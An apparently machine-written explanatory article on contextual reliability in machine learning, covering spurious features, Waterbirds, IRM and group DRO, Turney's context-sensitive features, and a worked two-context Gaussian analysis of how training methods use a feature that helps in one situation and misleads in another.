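# Contextual reliability: choosing which features a model should use in each situation

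## Features that help in one situation and mislead in another

Contextual reliability is a machine learning problem in which a model must do well both in situations where it should use a piece of evidence and in situations where it should ignore it. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) named the problem and defined it formally. In the paper's main example, a car braking in the next lane usually gives the driver alongside little useful information, but at a pedestrian crossing it may be the only sign of a person hidden behind the car.

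Most earlier work on robust models, meaning models that keep working when conditions change, treated each feature as either good or bad in every situation. That approach suits many cases.

### Spurious features

A feature is a property of the input that a model's output can depend on, such as a patch of pixels, a sensor reading or the speed of another car. Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels, the correct answers supplied with the training examples. Any feature that correlates with the label helps the model match it. The correlation may hold everywhere, or it may be an accident of how the data was collected, and it is often impossible to tell which from the training examples.

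*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to classify by position. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the training set, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

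Their review also collects failures of this kind from more serious systems. Image classifiers that recognised cows on grass missed them on a beach. A pneumonia detector worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

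The standard test case for this problem is Waterbirds, a set of edited bird photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of their original pictures and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

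A rule based only on the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly and get all the exceptions wrong. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the same rule would be right half the time.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a common image classifier, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. They measured its accuracy on four groups of images, one for each combination of bird type and background. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions that showed waterbirds on land, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem. It had fitted those exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

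Cases like these led to the usual division of features into reliable and spurious. Ghosal and colleagues define the two using the best robust predictor, which is the model with the lowest possible loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is) on the subpopulation where it does worst. A feature is reliable, or "non-spurious" in their terms, if this predictor's output varies as the feature varies, and spurious otherwise. Because the definition depends on the predictor's output, a feature can correlate strongly with the label in the training data and still be spurious, as the background is in Waterbirds.

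When a bird is blurred or half out of the frame, the water behind it is decent evidence of what kind of bird it is, and people use backgrounds in the same way. So this view's remedy, finding the spurious features and making the model ignore them, is a little too strong even for birds, as well as hard to carry out.

### The braking car in the next lane

When driving, the speed of the car in the next lane is a useful guide in some situations and misleading in others. If that car runs a red light, the driver alongside should not follow. If it slows to turn left, a driver going straight on has no reason to slow too, and stopping suddenly could cause a collision from behind. At a crosswalk, though, the other car may be braking for a pedestrian the driver alongside cannot see, which is a reason to stop.

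A model should use the neighbouring car's speed at the crosswalk but ignore it at the red light, so no fixed list of spurious features works in both cases.

The crosswalk example describes a real type of crash, which road-safety engineers call a "multiple threat". One driver stops to let a pedestrian cross, and a second vehicle, travelling the same way in another lane, hits the pedestrian in front of the stopped car. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations* (2005) covers 2,000 crossing sites in the United States, half of them marked. Multiple-threat crashes made up 33 (17.6%) of the 188 pedestrian crashes in marked crosswalks and none of the 41 in unmarked ones. These counts show that the situation is common enough to hurt people, but they include only crashes, so they can't be used to estimate how often a neighbouring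 car brakes for some other reason.

The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), a US reference for road designers, describes step by step what the second driver should do on a four-lane road. The driver, in the left lane, notices a car braking ahead in the right lane, which blocks the view of the pedestrian. The driver then sees the yield line and crosswalk markings, begins to slow, and anticipates somebody crossing from the right. In this account, the driver assumes that the other car has stopped for a pedestrian. The account is idealised, and the *Guidelines* rate it 4 on a scale from 0 (mostly expert judgement) to 6 (mostly data). Still, it closely matches the machine-learning example, because the driver uses both the braking and the road markings.

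Traffic law makes a similar distinction. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 46.61.235 Crosswalks* forbids a driver coming up from behind to overtake a vehicle that has stopped at a crosswalk to let someone cross. The California DMV's *California Driver’s Handbook* gives the same instruction and explains that the driver may not be able to see a pedestrian crossing. In Britain, The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* allows a driver in slow queues to pass on the left when the queue on the right is moving more slowly, but forbids overtaking the vehicle nearest a crossing when it has stopped to give way to pedestrians.

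Official advice varies on this point. The Federal Highway Administration's *Newspaper Article 7*, a template for local papers with an invented town and victim, tells drivers always to assume that other vehicles have stopped for a reason. That comes close to treating a stopped car as evidence in every situation, but the article asks drivers only to be cautious when passing, which is much less strict than a ban.

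### The same evidence at two base rates

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how one observation can matter so much in one place and so little in another. All the numbers in this calculation are invented. Let the neighbouring car brake in 90% of cases where a pedestrian is present and in 5% of cases where none is. Write $p$ for the probability of a pedestrian before anyone looks at the neighbour. Then

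$$P(\text{pedestrian} \mid \text{braking}) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}.$$

If a pedestrian is present in 10% of approaches to a crosswalk, then 100 of every 1,000 approaches have a pedestrian and 900 don't. The neighbour brakes in 90 of the 100 approaches with a pedestrian and in 45 of the 900 without one. So 90 of the 135 braking cases, or about 67%, involve a pedestrian.

Elsewhere on the road, suppose 0.1% of stretches have a pedestrian. Out of 100,000 stretches, 100 again have a pedestrian, and the neighbour brakes for the pedestrian in 90 of those. But the neighbour now also brakes in 4,995 of the 99,900 stretches without a pedestrian. When the neighbour brakes, the probability that there is a pedestrian is therefore 90 out of 5,085, or about 2%.

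| Situation | Before looking at the neighbour | Neighbour brakes | Neighbour does not brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to a crosswalk | 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| Elsewhere | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |

Braking multiplies the odds that a pedestrian is present by 18 (0.9 divided by 0.05) in both rows, so the final odds differ only because the starting odds do.

Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on what the model has to output and on how serious its mistakes are. If the model outputs a probability, the neighbour's braking changes it both at the crosswalk and elsewhere, so the feature is reliable in both places by the formal definition. Suppose instead that the model outputs a decision to stop, and that the car should stop whenever the probability exceeds some threshold between 2% and 67%. The neighbour's braking then determines whether the car stops at the crosswalk, but doesn't affect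 the decision elsewhere.

A careful driver might slow down for a 2% chance of a hidden pedestrian, but the invented numbers make that chance generously high. On a motorway, the starting chance might be closer to one in 100,000, and seeing another car brake would raise it only to about 0.02%. The 5% figure may also be wrong there, because away from crossings cars often brake for turns and obstructions, and each such cause makes braking weaker evidence of a pedestrian.

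A model might use the braking but have no information about whether there is a crosswalk. If 2% of its inputs come from crosswalk approaches, the same arithmetic gives a probability of about 5% whenever the neighbour brakes. That is far too low at the crosswalk and nearly three times too high everywhere else. More data of the same kind would not help, because 5% is the correct average over the two situations.

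### Contexts, subpopulations and two objectives

A context is the part of an input's situation that determines which features are reliable. In the example, "approaching a crosswalk" and "open road" are contexts. Ghosal and colleagues model each example as generated by first drawing a context $c$ from a finite list, then drawing an input $x$ and a label $y$ from that context's distribution. The contexts are latent, meaning the data may not record which one an example came from.

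A subpopulation, or group, is a part of the data on which accuracy matters separately, such as waterbirds on land or slowdowns caused by an accident. Researchers usually worry about rare subpopulations. Contexts divide the data differently, and one subpopulation can appear in several contexts. For example, cases where a neighbouring vehicle brakes and nobody is crossing occur both on open roads and at crosswalks.

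The ordinary robust objective scores a model by its worst subpopulation. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a model with parameters $\theta$, let $\ell$ be the loss, and let $P_k$ be the distribution of subpopulation $k$. Then

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta) = \max_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_k}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),y)\big].$$

The contextual objective takes the maximum over every pair of subpopulation and context:

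$$\mathrm{ConErr}_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta) = \max_{k,\,c}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{k,c}}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),y)\big].$$

Under the ordinary objective, good results in a common context can make up for bad results in a rare one within the same subpopulation. The contextual objective prevents this by using the loss from the worst context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of a subpopulation comes from open roads, where the model's average loss is 0.01, and 2% comes from crosswalks, where it is 1. The subpopulation's loss is about 0.03 under the ordinary objective and 1 under the contextual one. The contextual loss is never lower than the ordinary one, because an average can't exceed its largest component.

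Ghosal and colleagues' objective covers only contexts that occur in the training data, not new kinds of situations.

### Why the usual training methods are expected to struggle

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training, which chooses the parameters that give the lowest average loss over the training examples. Rare contexts carry little weight in that average. If crosswalks make up 2% of the data, a model can be badly wrong there and still have a low average loss, and the easiest way to lower the average is to rely on the features that work on the open road.

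Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from training data that comes in several environments, for example pictures from different places. It looks for a representation $\varphi$ of the input, and a classifier $w$ on top of it, such that the same $w$ is the best possible classifier in every environment at once; *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) calls the resulting model an invariant predictor. In the notation of *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), with $\mathcal{L}_e$ for the loss in environment $e$, the problem is

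$$\min_{\varphi,\,w} \sum_{e} \mathcal{L}_e(w\circ\varphi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w}\, \mathcal{L}_e(\bar w\circ\varphi)\ \text{for every } e.$$

The representation $\varphi$ is meant to exclude features whose relation to the label changes between environments. Ghosal and colleagues object that it then keeps the same features in every context, so the car either always uses the next lane's speed or never does. If every feature is reliable in some context, there is nothing to exclude and the method reduces to ERM.

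The objection is strongest against methods that keep or discard whole features. Read literally, the constraint would also allow a representation that combined "crosswalk ahead" with "neighbour braking" into a single probability of a pedestrian, since that number means the same thing in every context. But training may not find such a combination. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives a separate reason for doubt by constructing a predictor that nearly satisfies a penalty version of the constraint but behaves like ERM on inputs far from the training data.

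Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss on whichever training group has the highest loss. It needs a group label on every training example, but not at test time. On standard Waterbirds it helps a great deal once something stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly, because when the loss is almost zero on every group, the method has nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% with default settings and 86.0% when they stopped training early, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training.

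Group DRO has trouble here because its groups don't account for context. Without context labels, it can minimise only the ordinary objective, and a group with many open-road examples and a few crosswalk ones will still have a low average loss when the model gets only the crosswalk examples wrong. Splitting the groups by context as well would fix the objective, but someone would have to label the context of every training example. Ghosal and colleagues' method, Explicit Non-spurious feature Prediction (ENP), instead has annotators mark the reliable features on a fraction of the examples.

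## Deciding whether to drop a feature, keep it or use it by context

All of these training methods depend on someone having already noticed the problem. A practitioner with one dataset and one average accuracy usually hasn't noticed it, because a feature that misleads the model in a rare context can still raise the average. Detecting the problem requires comparing contexts, and it helps to know beforehand what sort of dependence to look for.

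### Stand-ins, backups and reversals

Some features stand in for something the model can't observe, as the neighbouring car's braking does for a hidden pedestrian. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives another example. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness, although neither causes the other. A stand-in works only where its link to the hidden cause holds, so brightness would predict the tide poorly beside a street lamp. If somebody later adds the hidden cause to the inputs, the stand-in should stop helping.

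Other features are backups, which matter when the main evidence is poor, as when water in the background helps identify a blurred bird. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes a backup in language, a default answer that is right only when the question contains nothing more specific. In 2022, the sensible default answer to "who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden. If the question specified 2019, the answer was Donald Trump, and if it was about the first season of *The West Wing*, the answer was Josiah Bartlet.

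A feature's relation to the label can also reverse. The word "good" suggests a positive review until "not" comes before it.

The remedy depends on the pattern. With a stand-in or a backup, the model only has to give the feature less weight in some contexts. With a reversal, it has to interpret the same value in opposite ways depending on the context, and ignoring the feature discards useful evidence in every context.

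### Turney's definitions

Machine learning had a vocabulary for this long before anyone wrote about contextual reliability. Turney, in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, built on definitions of relevance that John and colleagues had published in 1994. Let $Y$ be the class, $X_i$ a feature and $S'$ some set of the other features. Then $X_i$ is relevant given $S'$ if, for at least one choice of values,

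$$P(Y=y \mid X_i=x_i,\, S'=s') \neq P(Y=y \mid S'=s').$$

A primary feature is relevant even when $S'$ is empty, so it is informative by itself. A contextual feature is relevant only when combined with at least one other feature. An irrelevant feature is not relevant for any choice of $S'$. For a system that classifies spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual and the speaker's hair colour is irrelevant.

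Turney also defines two features as weakly context-sensitive to each other if, for some values of the remaining features, each adds information to the other. This relation is symmetric. Turney's intuition was that context-sensitivity runs in one direction, but people who discussed it with Turney were divided, so the paper also defines a stronger, one-way version. $X_i$ is strongly context-sensitive to $X_j$ if the two are weakly context-sensitive to each other, $X_i$ is primary and $X_j$ is contextual. The vowel's spectrum can therefore be strongly context-sensitive to the accent, but not the reverse.

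Turney illustrates the definitions with a small probability table, from which the chance that the class is 1 works out as follows.

| | $X_2$ unknown | $X_2=0$ | $X_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1=0$ | 56% | 70% | 47% |
| $X_1=1$ | 44% | 30% | 53% |

Without any features, the chance of class 1 is 50%, and knowing only $X_2$ doesn't change it. By itself, $X_1=1$ is evidence against class 1, but when $X_2=1$ it is weak evidence for class 1. So $X_1$ is primary and $X_2$ is contextual.

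The word "contextual" is easy to misread here. In Turney's sense it describes the accent, which a model uses to interpret the spectrum. The strict definition also excludes some things that people would call context. A crosswalk, for example, is a primary feature because it raises the chance of a pedestrian on its own, so the neighbour's braking is only weakly context-sensitive to it.

### A two-bit example

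Suppose a cue takes the values 0 and 1 equally often. In context A the label equals the cue, and in context B it takes the other value. The model has no other evidence.

| Rule | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall, 50% of data from A | Overall, 80% of data from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the cue | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follow the cue | 100% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Follow it in A, reverse it in B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

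When the contexts are equally common, the cue and the label are uncorrelated in the pooled data, and no rule based on the cue alone does better than chance. A practitioner who screened features one at a time would therefore drop the cue. When 80% of the data comes from A, following the cue is 80% accurate overall, so the same practitioner would keep it, even though it is always wrong in B.

A feature's category in Turney's scheme also depends on the mix of contexts. When the contexts are equally common, the cue and the context are both contextual features, since neither is informative alone. When one context makes up 80% of the data, the cue becomes primary. The rule linking cue, context and label is the same in both cases, so a feature's correlation with the label in pooled data depends partly on how often each context occurs.

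Recording the context is not always enough. A linear classifier that takes the cue and the context as separate inputs can get at most three of their four combinations right. To get all four right, the practitioner needs to add an input that represents the combination of cue and context, or use a model that can learn it.

### Comparing three models in each context

One way to decide is to train three models in the same way on the same examples, and measure each one's accuracy separately in every context: a "blind" model without the feature, a "plain" model with it, and an "informed" model with both the feature and the context. The test examples should come from conditions like those in which the model will be used. A random slice of the training data would contain the same accidental patterns from how the data were collected, so a pneumonia detector that recognises hospitals would still score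 well.

The results below are invented. Each cell gives the accuracy in context A and then in context B.

| Blind | Plain | Informed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 80 | 80 / 71 | 80 / 80 | Drop the feature |
| 80 / 80 | 90 / 87 | 90 / 87 | Keep it everywhere |
| 80 / 80 | 91 / 68 | 91 / 80 | Use it in A, ignore it in B |
| 80 / 80 | 91 / 68 | 91 / 89 | Use it in both, in different ways |
| 80 / 80 | 91 / 68 | 91 / 73 | Unresolved |

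The first comparison is between the informed model and the blind model. If the informed model is no better in any context, the feature doesn't help even under the best conditions, and the practitioner should drop it. If the informed model is better in some context, the next step is to compare it with the plain model. If those two perform equally well, the context label adds nothing, either because the feature works the same way everywhere or because the plain model already infers the context from the rest of the input. If the informed model is clearly better, the practitioner should use the feature by context.

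Its margin over the blind model in B also helps to identify the pattern. No margin means that the feature is merely useless there. A large margin suggests a reversal if the plain model also does badly in B. When the feature is a backup, the blind model does worse in the context where the main evidence is poor, and the feature makes up part of the difference.

In the last row, the informed model is given the context but still does worse in B than a model without the feature. There may be too few examples from B, the context labels may be too coarse, or the model may be unable to combine the context with the feature. Dropping the feature is the safer choice until somebody finds the cause.

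Another check takes less compute because it needs no retraining. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) shuffled one feature at a time among the test examples and recorded how far accuracy fell. This measures how much an existing model relies on a feature, but it can't show what a better model would gain from it. In the two-bit example with equal contexts, shuffling a feature would not lower the accuracy of a plain model that has learned nothing.

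### How the comparison can mislead

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, ran the blind and plain parts of such a comparison on celebrity photographs. They trained two networks to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, each on 1,000 labelled examples. One network received the photograph and a label for whether the person was wearing earrings, and the other received only the photograph.

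| Group | Share of photographs | With the earrings label | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The pooled difference is one percentage point, which most people would ignore, but one group gains 26 points from removing the feature and another loses 11.

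The groups in this table depend on lipstick, which is the label the model has to predict, so nobody could sort a new photograph into them before making the prediction. Any feature that correlates with a label also tends to help where the two agree and hurt where they don't. The table therefore doesn't show that the model should use earrings by context. A split by context must use information the model could have before it predicts, such as the lighting or the source of the picture.

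Small groups also make results less certain. If a context has 50 test examples and a model gets 80% of them right, the usual 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way, so a nine-point drop like the one in the first row of invented results could easily be chance. Testing both models on the same examples narrows the uncertainty, and so does repeating the training, as Khani and Liang did when they ran each experiment 50 times. Turney notes that random variation in a finite sample also makes nearly every feature look primary under the definitions. The remedy is to count a feature as primary only if it shifts the class probability by more than a threshold, which a significance test can supply.

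A practitioner with few examples from a rare context can construct more, but constructed examples can differ from ordinary ones in more than the intended feature. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models tend to answer "yes" in this task whenever the two sentences share most of their words. On pairs with high overlap where the right answer was "no", the model scored 93.6% on ordinary examples and 56.2% on a purpose-built challenge set. The challenge set also used grammatical constructions that were rare in training, such as certain passives, so the gap doesn't measure reliance on overlap alone.

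The worst case is a context that nobody recorded, because an informed model can't be trained without it. The practitioner can try a substitute, such as the camera, the hospital or the time of day, or have people label a few hundred examples. Reading the plain model's errors may also help. In the two-bit example with 80% of the data from A, every error comes from B, so a reader might notice what the errors have in common. If A and B are equally common, the errors can come from both, and there may be no pattern to see.

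### What "spurious" should mean

Whether to drop a feature depends on what makes it spurious, and researchers disagree about that. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it isn't causal, but very few of the 65 machine learning papers that Bell and Wang analysed used a causal definition. In the rest, a correlation counted as spurious if it was irrelevant to the task, didn't carry over to new data, wasn't something a person would use, or did harm. The metal token in the pneumonia X-rays is spurious by all of these definitions. Features that depend on context are harder to classify. For example, a careful driver uses a neighbouring car's braking as a cue only in some places.

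*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label. That leaves no room for a feature that is predictive in some contexts. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) has a more careful definition, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and compares training with deployment:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(deployment)}.$$

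The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". So the spurious part adds information about the target during training and none in deployment. By this standard, the two-bit cue isn't spurious in a deployment that includes A, B or both, as long as the core part includes the context, because the cue still determines the label once the context is known. The neighbour's speed could be spurious for a car that drives only on motorways but not for one that also drives in town.

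Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, say the field still has no unified definition of a shortcut, and list three that are in use: a feature that fails when the data changes, one whose link to the label isn't causal, and one that small adversarial changes can break. They define a shortcut relative to another feature, as the one a given model wrongly relies on more. They measure this bias on pairs of examples where the two features disagree, using a score from 0 to 1. In the two-bit example, a model that follows only the cue scores 1 when the cue is compared with the correct combination of cue and context.

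That conclusion seems right, because the problem is how the model uses the cue. But the theory assumes a core feature that always matches the label, and there may be no such feature on the road, because the second driver can't tell for certain from what they see whether somebody is behind the stopped car.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) avoids that assumption by comparing a model with the best possible classifier. When two imperfect features are correlated, the best classifier may rely somewhat on the weaker one, so the paper counts only reliance beyond that as bias. In its synthetic data, the core feature indicated the class correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85% of the time. Networks still relied too heavily on the shortcut when its signal was 64 times stronger in the input. Comparing a model with the best classifier fits the three-model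 test well, because the informed model roughly estimates the best use of a feature.

### The argument over removal

Khani and Liang showed that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the feature adds no information to the others. Let the target be $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature be $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so $s=1$ and $y=2$. Many sets of weights fit that example, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without $s$, the model learns $2z_1$ and gives $z_2$ no weight. With $s$, it learns $z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$.

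The true weight on $z_2$ is 2. If $\alpha$ is 2, the model with the spurious feature is exactly right, and removing the feature makes it worse. If $\alpha$ is −2, the model with the feature is off by 4 and the model without it is off by 2, so removal helps. The effect comes from having too little data to determine the weights. In one image experiment, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew.

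Language researchers debated balancing datasets by adding or deleting examples until a feature no longer predicts the label. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasted this view with a causal one, in which these correlations aren't all equivalent.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argued that balancing can't do what people want it to do. Their toy training set has four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears equally often with each label, but a model can memorise the word pairs and then misread "not very good" as positive. Balancing the pairs as well would go too far. If the label is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, for example, balancing the pairs of bits would leave nothing to learn.

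They also thought complete balance would be undesirable, because it would remove the default knowledge that people use when a text is vague. As remedies, they preferred richer contexts in the training data and models that can decline to answer. They gave a sentiment classifier an ambiguous sentence saying that, to the writer's "great surprise", a film had turned out different from expected, and the classifier returned "positive" with 99.99% confidence.

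Joshi and colleagues explained why removal works for some features and fails for others. They measure a feature's necessity by the chance that replacing it would change the label, and its sufficiency by the chance that adding it to an example would produce the label. A director's name in a film review is low on both measures. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. They call both features spurious, since their definition requires only that a feature isn't fully sufficient, and they admit that nearly every feature in language might meet this definition.

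The experiments support this distinction. The team planted an irrelevant feature, a double exclamation mark, and compared it with word overlap, which is often necessary. To erase each feature, they repeatedly removed from a model's internal representation whatever a linear classifier could use to detect it. Erasing the exclamation marks barely affected accuracy on the task, but erasing word overlap greatly reduced it. Balancing the data gave similar results. Models trained on balanced data did about equally well with and without the punctuation, while models trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones.

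The case for discarding an irrelevant feature is therefore easy, and the case for discarding some useful ones is stronger than these critics suggest. Khani and Liang rescored their lipstick models, counting a photograph as correct only if the prediction was right whichever value the earrings label took. Accuracy fell from 83.5% to 66.7% for the model with the label and stayed at 82.5% for the model without it. They then recovered most of the one point of accuracy lost by dropping the label. They used the model with the label to predict the answers for 50,000 unlabelled photographs, and trained a new model without the earrings label on those predictions and the original examples. The new model reached 83.2% overall and 58.7% on the earrings-only group.

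Using a feature by context also adds a way to fail, because the model has to recognise the context. In the two-bit example, every misread context produces a wrong answer, so a model that recognises the context 90% of the time is right 90% of the time. If other evidence in the input gave 95% accuracy without the cue, the model would do better to ignore the cue.

Marty and colleagues found that networks can develop this kind of dependence on their own when they have enough data. They trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones in images with watermarks, which came from a different set in each training environment. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on the shape of the digit. With more data, they relied on the watermarks instead, which were more accurate in training but could fail in a new environment. A practitioner who expects new contexts may reasonably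 give up a few points of accuracy to avoid this dependence, and should rerun the three-model test whenever the training set grows a lot.

Some features have to be dropped because they cause harm. Schwartz and Stanovsky, who oppose balancing in general, make an exception for social stereotypes. When Khani and Liang removed words such as "gay" and "black" from the inputs of a toxic-comment detector, overall accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.0%. Across the identity terms, the widest gap in accuracy on harmless comments shrank from 20.5 points to 1.8. However, while accuracy on harmless comments containing the word "gay" rose by 19 points, accuracy on toxic comments containing it fell by 40.

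## What each training method does on a two-context problem, with numbers

In the two-bit example, a model that ignored the cue could only guess. Ghosal and colleagues analysed a problem where a second feature works equally well in both contexts, so a model can ignore the unreliable cue and still do fairly well. They used it to compare their method, ENP, with ordinary training (ERM), IRM, a version of group DRO that takes account of context, and a separate classifier for each context. Every feature follows a normal distribution, so anyone can calculate each method's accuracy with a formula and a table of the normal curve.

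### Three features and two contexts

The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. An example comes from the common context $c_1$ with probability $p_c$, and otherwise from the rare context $c_2$. Each of the three features is a list of $d$ numbers with these distributions:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_1 &\sim \mathcal N(\mu y,\ \sigma^2 I) &&\text{in both contexts}\\
x_2 &\sim \mathcal N(\mu y,\ \gamma\sigma^2 I) &&\text{in } c_1\\
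x_2 &\sim \mathcal N(-\mu y,\ \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\sigma^2 I) &&\text{in } c_2\\
x_3 &\sim \mathcal N(\mu,\ \eta^2 I) &&\text{in } c_1\\
x_3 &\sim \mathcal N(-\mu,\ \eta^2 I) &&\text{in } c_2
\end{aligned}$$

The first entry in each bracket is the mean, and the second is the variance of every coordinate. The vector $\mu$ is fixed, $\sigma$ and $\eta$ set the amount of noise, and $\gamma$ is well below 1.

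The simplest case has one number per feature, with $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.25$. Then $x_1$ is the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second feature, $x_2$, is the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in $c_1$, and the opposite of the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 2 in $c_2$. The third feature is near 1 in $c_1$ and near −1 in $c_2$, whatever the label. Predicting the label from the sign of $x_1$ alone gives 84.1% accuracy in both contexts. The sign of $x_2$ alone gives 97.7% in $c_1$ and 30.9% in $c_2$.

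In Turney's terms, $x_3$ is a contextual feature, because it carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model interpret $x_2$. Ghosal and colleagues treat both $x_1$ and $x_2$ as reliable in $c_1$, but only $x_1$ in $c_2$.

Lowering the parameter $\gamma$ makes $x_2$ cleaner in $c_1$ and noisier in $c_2$, so this family of problems doesn't include a cue that is very accurate in one context and consistently wrong in the other.

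### The accuracy of a linear rule

A linear rule multiplies each feature by a weight vector, adds the results, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. Putting weight on $x_3$ doesn't help, because it shifts the total the same way for both labels and cannot change how the rule uses $x_2$. The linear classifier in the two-bit example had the same problem when the cue and the context were separate inputs.

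Weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ that point away from $\mu$ only add noise. The rules worth considering therefore have the weights $w_1 = a\mu$ and $w_2 = b\mu$, for two numbers $a$ and $b$. In $c_1$, the total multiplied by the label is

$$y\,(w_1\cdot x_1 + w_2\cdot x_2) = (a+b)\,\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2(a^2+\gamma b^2)$. The rule is right whenever this quantity is positive. The probability of that depends on the mean divided by the standard deviation. In $c_2$ the calculation is the same, except that $x_2$ contributes $-b$ to the mean and $b^2/\gamma$ to the variance. So

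$$\text{Acc}_{1} = F\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{a^2+\gamma b^2}}\right),\qquad
\text{Acc}_{2} = F\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2/\gamma}}\right).$$

$F(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, so $F(0)$ is 50% and $F(1)$ is 84.1%. The paper expresses it using the complementary error function, as $F(t) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{erfc}(-t/\sqrt2)$. When $a$ is positive, only the ratio of $b$ to $a$ matters.

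The paper's theorem gives formulas but no worked numbers. The percentages below come from setting $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.25$. They assume unlimited training data until the discussion of small samples.

### One rule for both contexts

ERM minimises the average loss, so as $p_c$ approaches 1, it fits only $c_1$. The best rule for $c_1$ weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. Since $x_2$ has a quarter of the variance of $x_1$, it gets four times the weight, so $a=1$ and $b=4$. The accuracy is $F(5/\sqrt5)$, or 98.7%, in $c_1$ and $F(-3/\sqrt{65})$, or 35.5%, in $c_2$, which is worse than guessing.

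That figure is a limit, and ERM gets near it only when $c_2$ is very rare. The analysis uses the exponential loss, $e^{-ys}$ for a total of $s$, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Even a few examples from $c_2$ therefore restrain the weight on $x_2$. At $p_c = 0.95$, the rule with the lowest average loss has $b \approx 0.54a$, and its accuracy is about 93% in $c_1$ and 62% in $c_2$. With these settings, ERM does worse than chance in $c_2$ only if that context supplies fewer than about one example in 320. (The paper also caps the overall length of the weight vector at 1. These figures assume that the cap has no effect, which holds if the inputs are on a large enough scale.)

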